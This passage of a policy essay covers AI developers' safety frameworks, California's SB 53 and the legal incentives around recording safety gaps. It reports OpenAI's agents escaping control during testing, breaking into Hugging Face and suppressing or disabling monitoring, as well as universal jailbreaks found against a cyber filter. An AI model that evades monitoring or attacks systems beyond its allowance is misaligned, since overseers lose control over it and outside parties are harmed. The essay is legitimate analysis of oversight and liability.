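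The critics still have the better argument, because the condition isn't in the column of requirements, where a reader would look to find out what OpenAI must do. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. In a post for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher notes that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed.

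OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. It also had only substitutes for a robust test of long-range autonomy, but in that case it concluded that the safeguards weren't needed. A US government body that tested the model found that it was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. That is a reason for the same caution about autonomy, though it doesn't prove that the model could run an attack without direction.

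California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and nobody seems to have announced a ruling or a penalty. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the models behind the breach clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. Those models included the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so the breach doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

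### The trouble with self-written rules

OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Johnston called the accusation "especially embarrassing" for OpenAI because the law requires so little. According to Gallagher, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and OpenAI was then worth $730 billion.

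Companies can respond to a law like this by promising less, since a developer that makes only vague promises in the document the law requires will rarely break them. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed voluntary.

According to Gallagher, vague wording also helped Google. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on one reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its evaluation of the older model still applied, then added that it had done further tests.

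A regulator could prove a breach of a numerical limit far more easily than one that depends on how to read two columns of a table. In August 2025, before SB 53, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks SB 53's flexibility may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good technical standards. Gallagher accepts the point about legislators but doesn't think companies should write the standards instead. She compares AI with accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. In the meantime, regulators could interpret ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance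 policies. That practice would have given OpenAI a good reason to fix its wording before February.

### When candour becomes evidence

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Its two claims rest on older and broader laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed and tested models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

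Those words could matter in court because foreseeable harm is enough for negligence, but in a 2017 nuisance case about lead paint, a California appeal court required proof that manufacturers had actually known about the hazard. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a more cautious allegation, that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. This covers both ignoring the signs, which looks like recklessness, and missing them, which may be only negligence.

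Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents had suppressed or disabled monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

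OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Sharing a problem with others is at best a partial defence under the reasoning of the tugboat case. OpenAI has a stronger point about fairness, because the state would have had less to quote from a rival that had looked less hard or published less.

California says OpenAI has not been candid and answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

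The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would probably cost it far more.

A debt card would make even better evidence than a blog post, since it records the gap, the date and the person who accepted it. Suppose a gap has a 4% chance of causing an injury that would cost the developer $50 million in court. Investigating halves the chance, but the developer's records then prove that it knew about the gap, and punitive damages raise the cost of an injury to $150 million. Its expected loss rises from $2 million to $3 million, so the developer saves money by not investigating, even though this leaves the public at twice the risk.

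Staff may feel this pressure well before a lawsuit. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its strict commitments had created enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Kierans and colleagues report that researchers found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster.

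But records can also protect a company. Kierans and colleagues cite work on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that thorough records of good governance can significantly reduce liability. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex shows how one document can help both sides in a lawsuit. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours attacking an important cybersecurity filter and found six complete universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that worked on every test example. OpenAI decided that these were "not blocking" and that it would repair them later. A claimant would quote that phrase, and OpenAI could answer that it had paid for the attacks, weighed the results and had other safeguards in place.

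The card is more likely to help if OpenAI repaired the jailbreaks promptly. A register that shows a known gap, a reasonable limit and a repair on schedule is evidence of care, but one that shows a developer accepting the same gap again every quarter without new evidence would rightly count against it.

### Making it safer to look

A legislature could stop claimants from using some internal safety records in court. American federal courts already have a similar rule for repairs. If a company makes a product safer after an accident, a claimant generally can't use the change to prove negligence or a defect, because otherwise companies might put off repairs. The rule doesn't cover records the company wrote before the accident.

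Hospitals have broader protection. Since 2005, federal law has shielded the analyses they prepare for patient safety organisations, but not the underlying medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect frank staff discussions of a gap while keeping test results, incident logs and release decisions available to courts. Without that distinction, developers could hide the facts of a case by filing them as safety analysis, and injured people would lose the evidence they need.

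Kierans and colleagues suggest going further and capping the liability of developers with certified safety practices, as the United States does for nuclear power. A cap could encourage companies to join, but it would also recreate the judgment-proof problem, since a developer would have little financial reason to prevent harm beyond the cap. Preventing that harm would then depend almost entirely on certification, so an inspector would need the power to withdraw it.

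Outside auditors make it harder for a developer to keep quiet about a gap, provided that the developer doesn't choose what they check. Gallagher points out that an auditor checking Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, because the framework is easy to satisfy. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless it has third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A court could impose that oversight on OpenAI alone, but a statute would also apply to its rivals.

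Employees also need a safe way to report what managers would rather not record. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the law protects staff who report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. That list doesn't include journalists or outside researchers. An employee would need some other protection to report a gap that couldn't lead to dozens of deaths, unless the developer had broken SB 53.

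Protecting companies that are candid about safety gaps won't help much if they are still better off not knowing about them, so the law also has to penalise companies that don't look for gaps. It already does to some extent. A company can be negligent for failing to run an obvious test, and courts can treat deliberate efforts to avoid learning a fact as knowledge of it. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

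An explicit duty to investigate would make this more predictable. In the example of the 4% risk, suppose courts doubled the $50 million award against a developer that had skipped a required test. Failing to investigate would then cost the developer $4 million on average, compared with $3 million for investigating. Regulators would have to decide which tests are obvious enough to require. They could reasonably start with a safety test in every language on a chatbot's menu.
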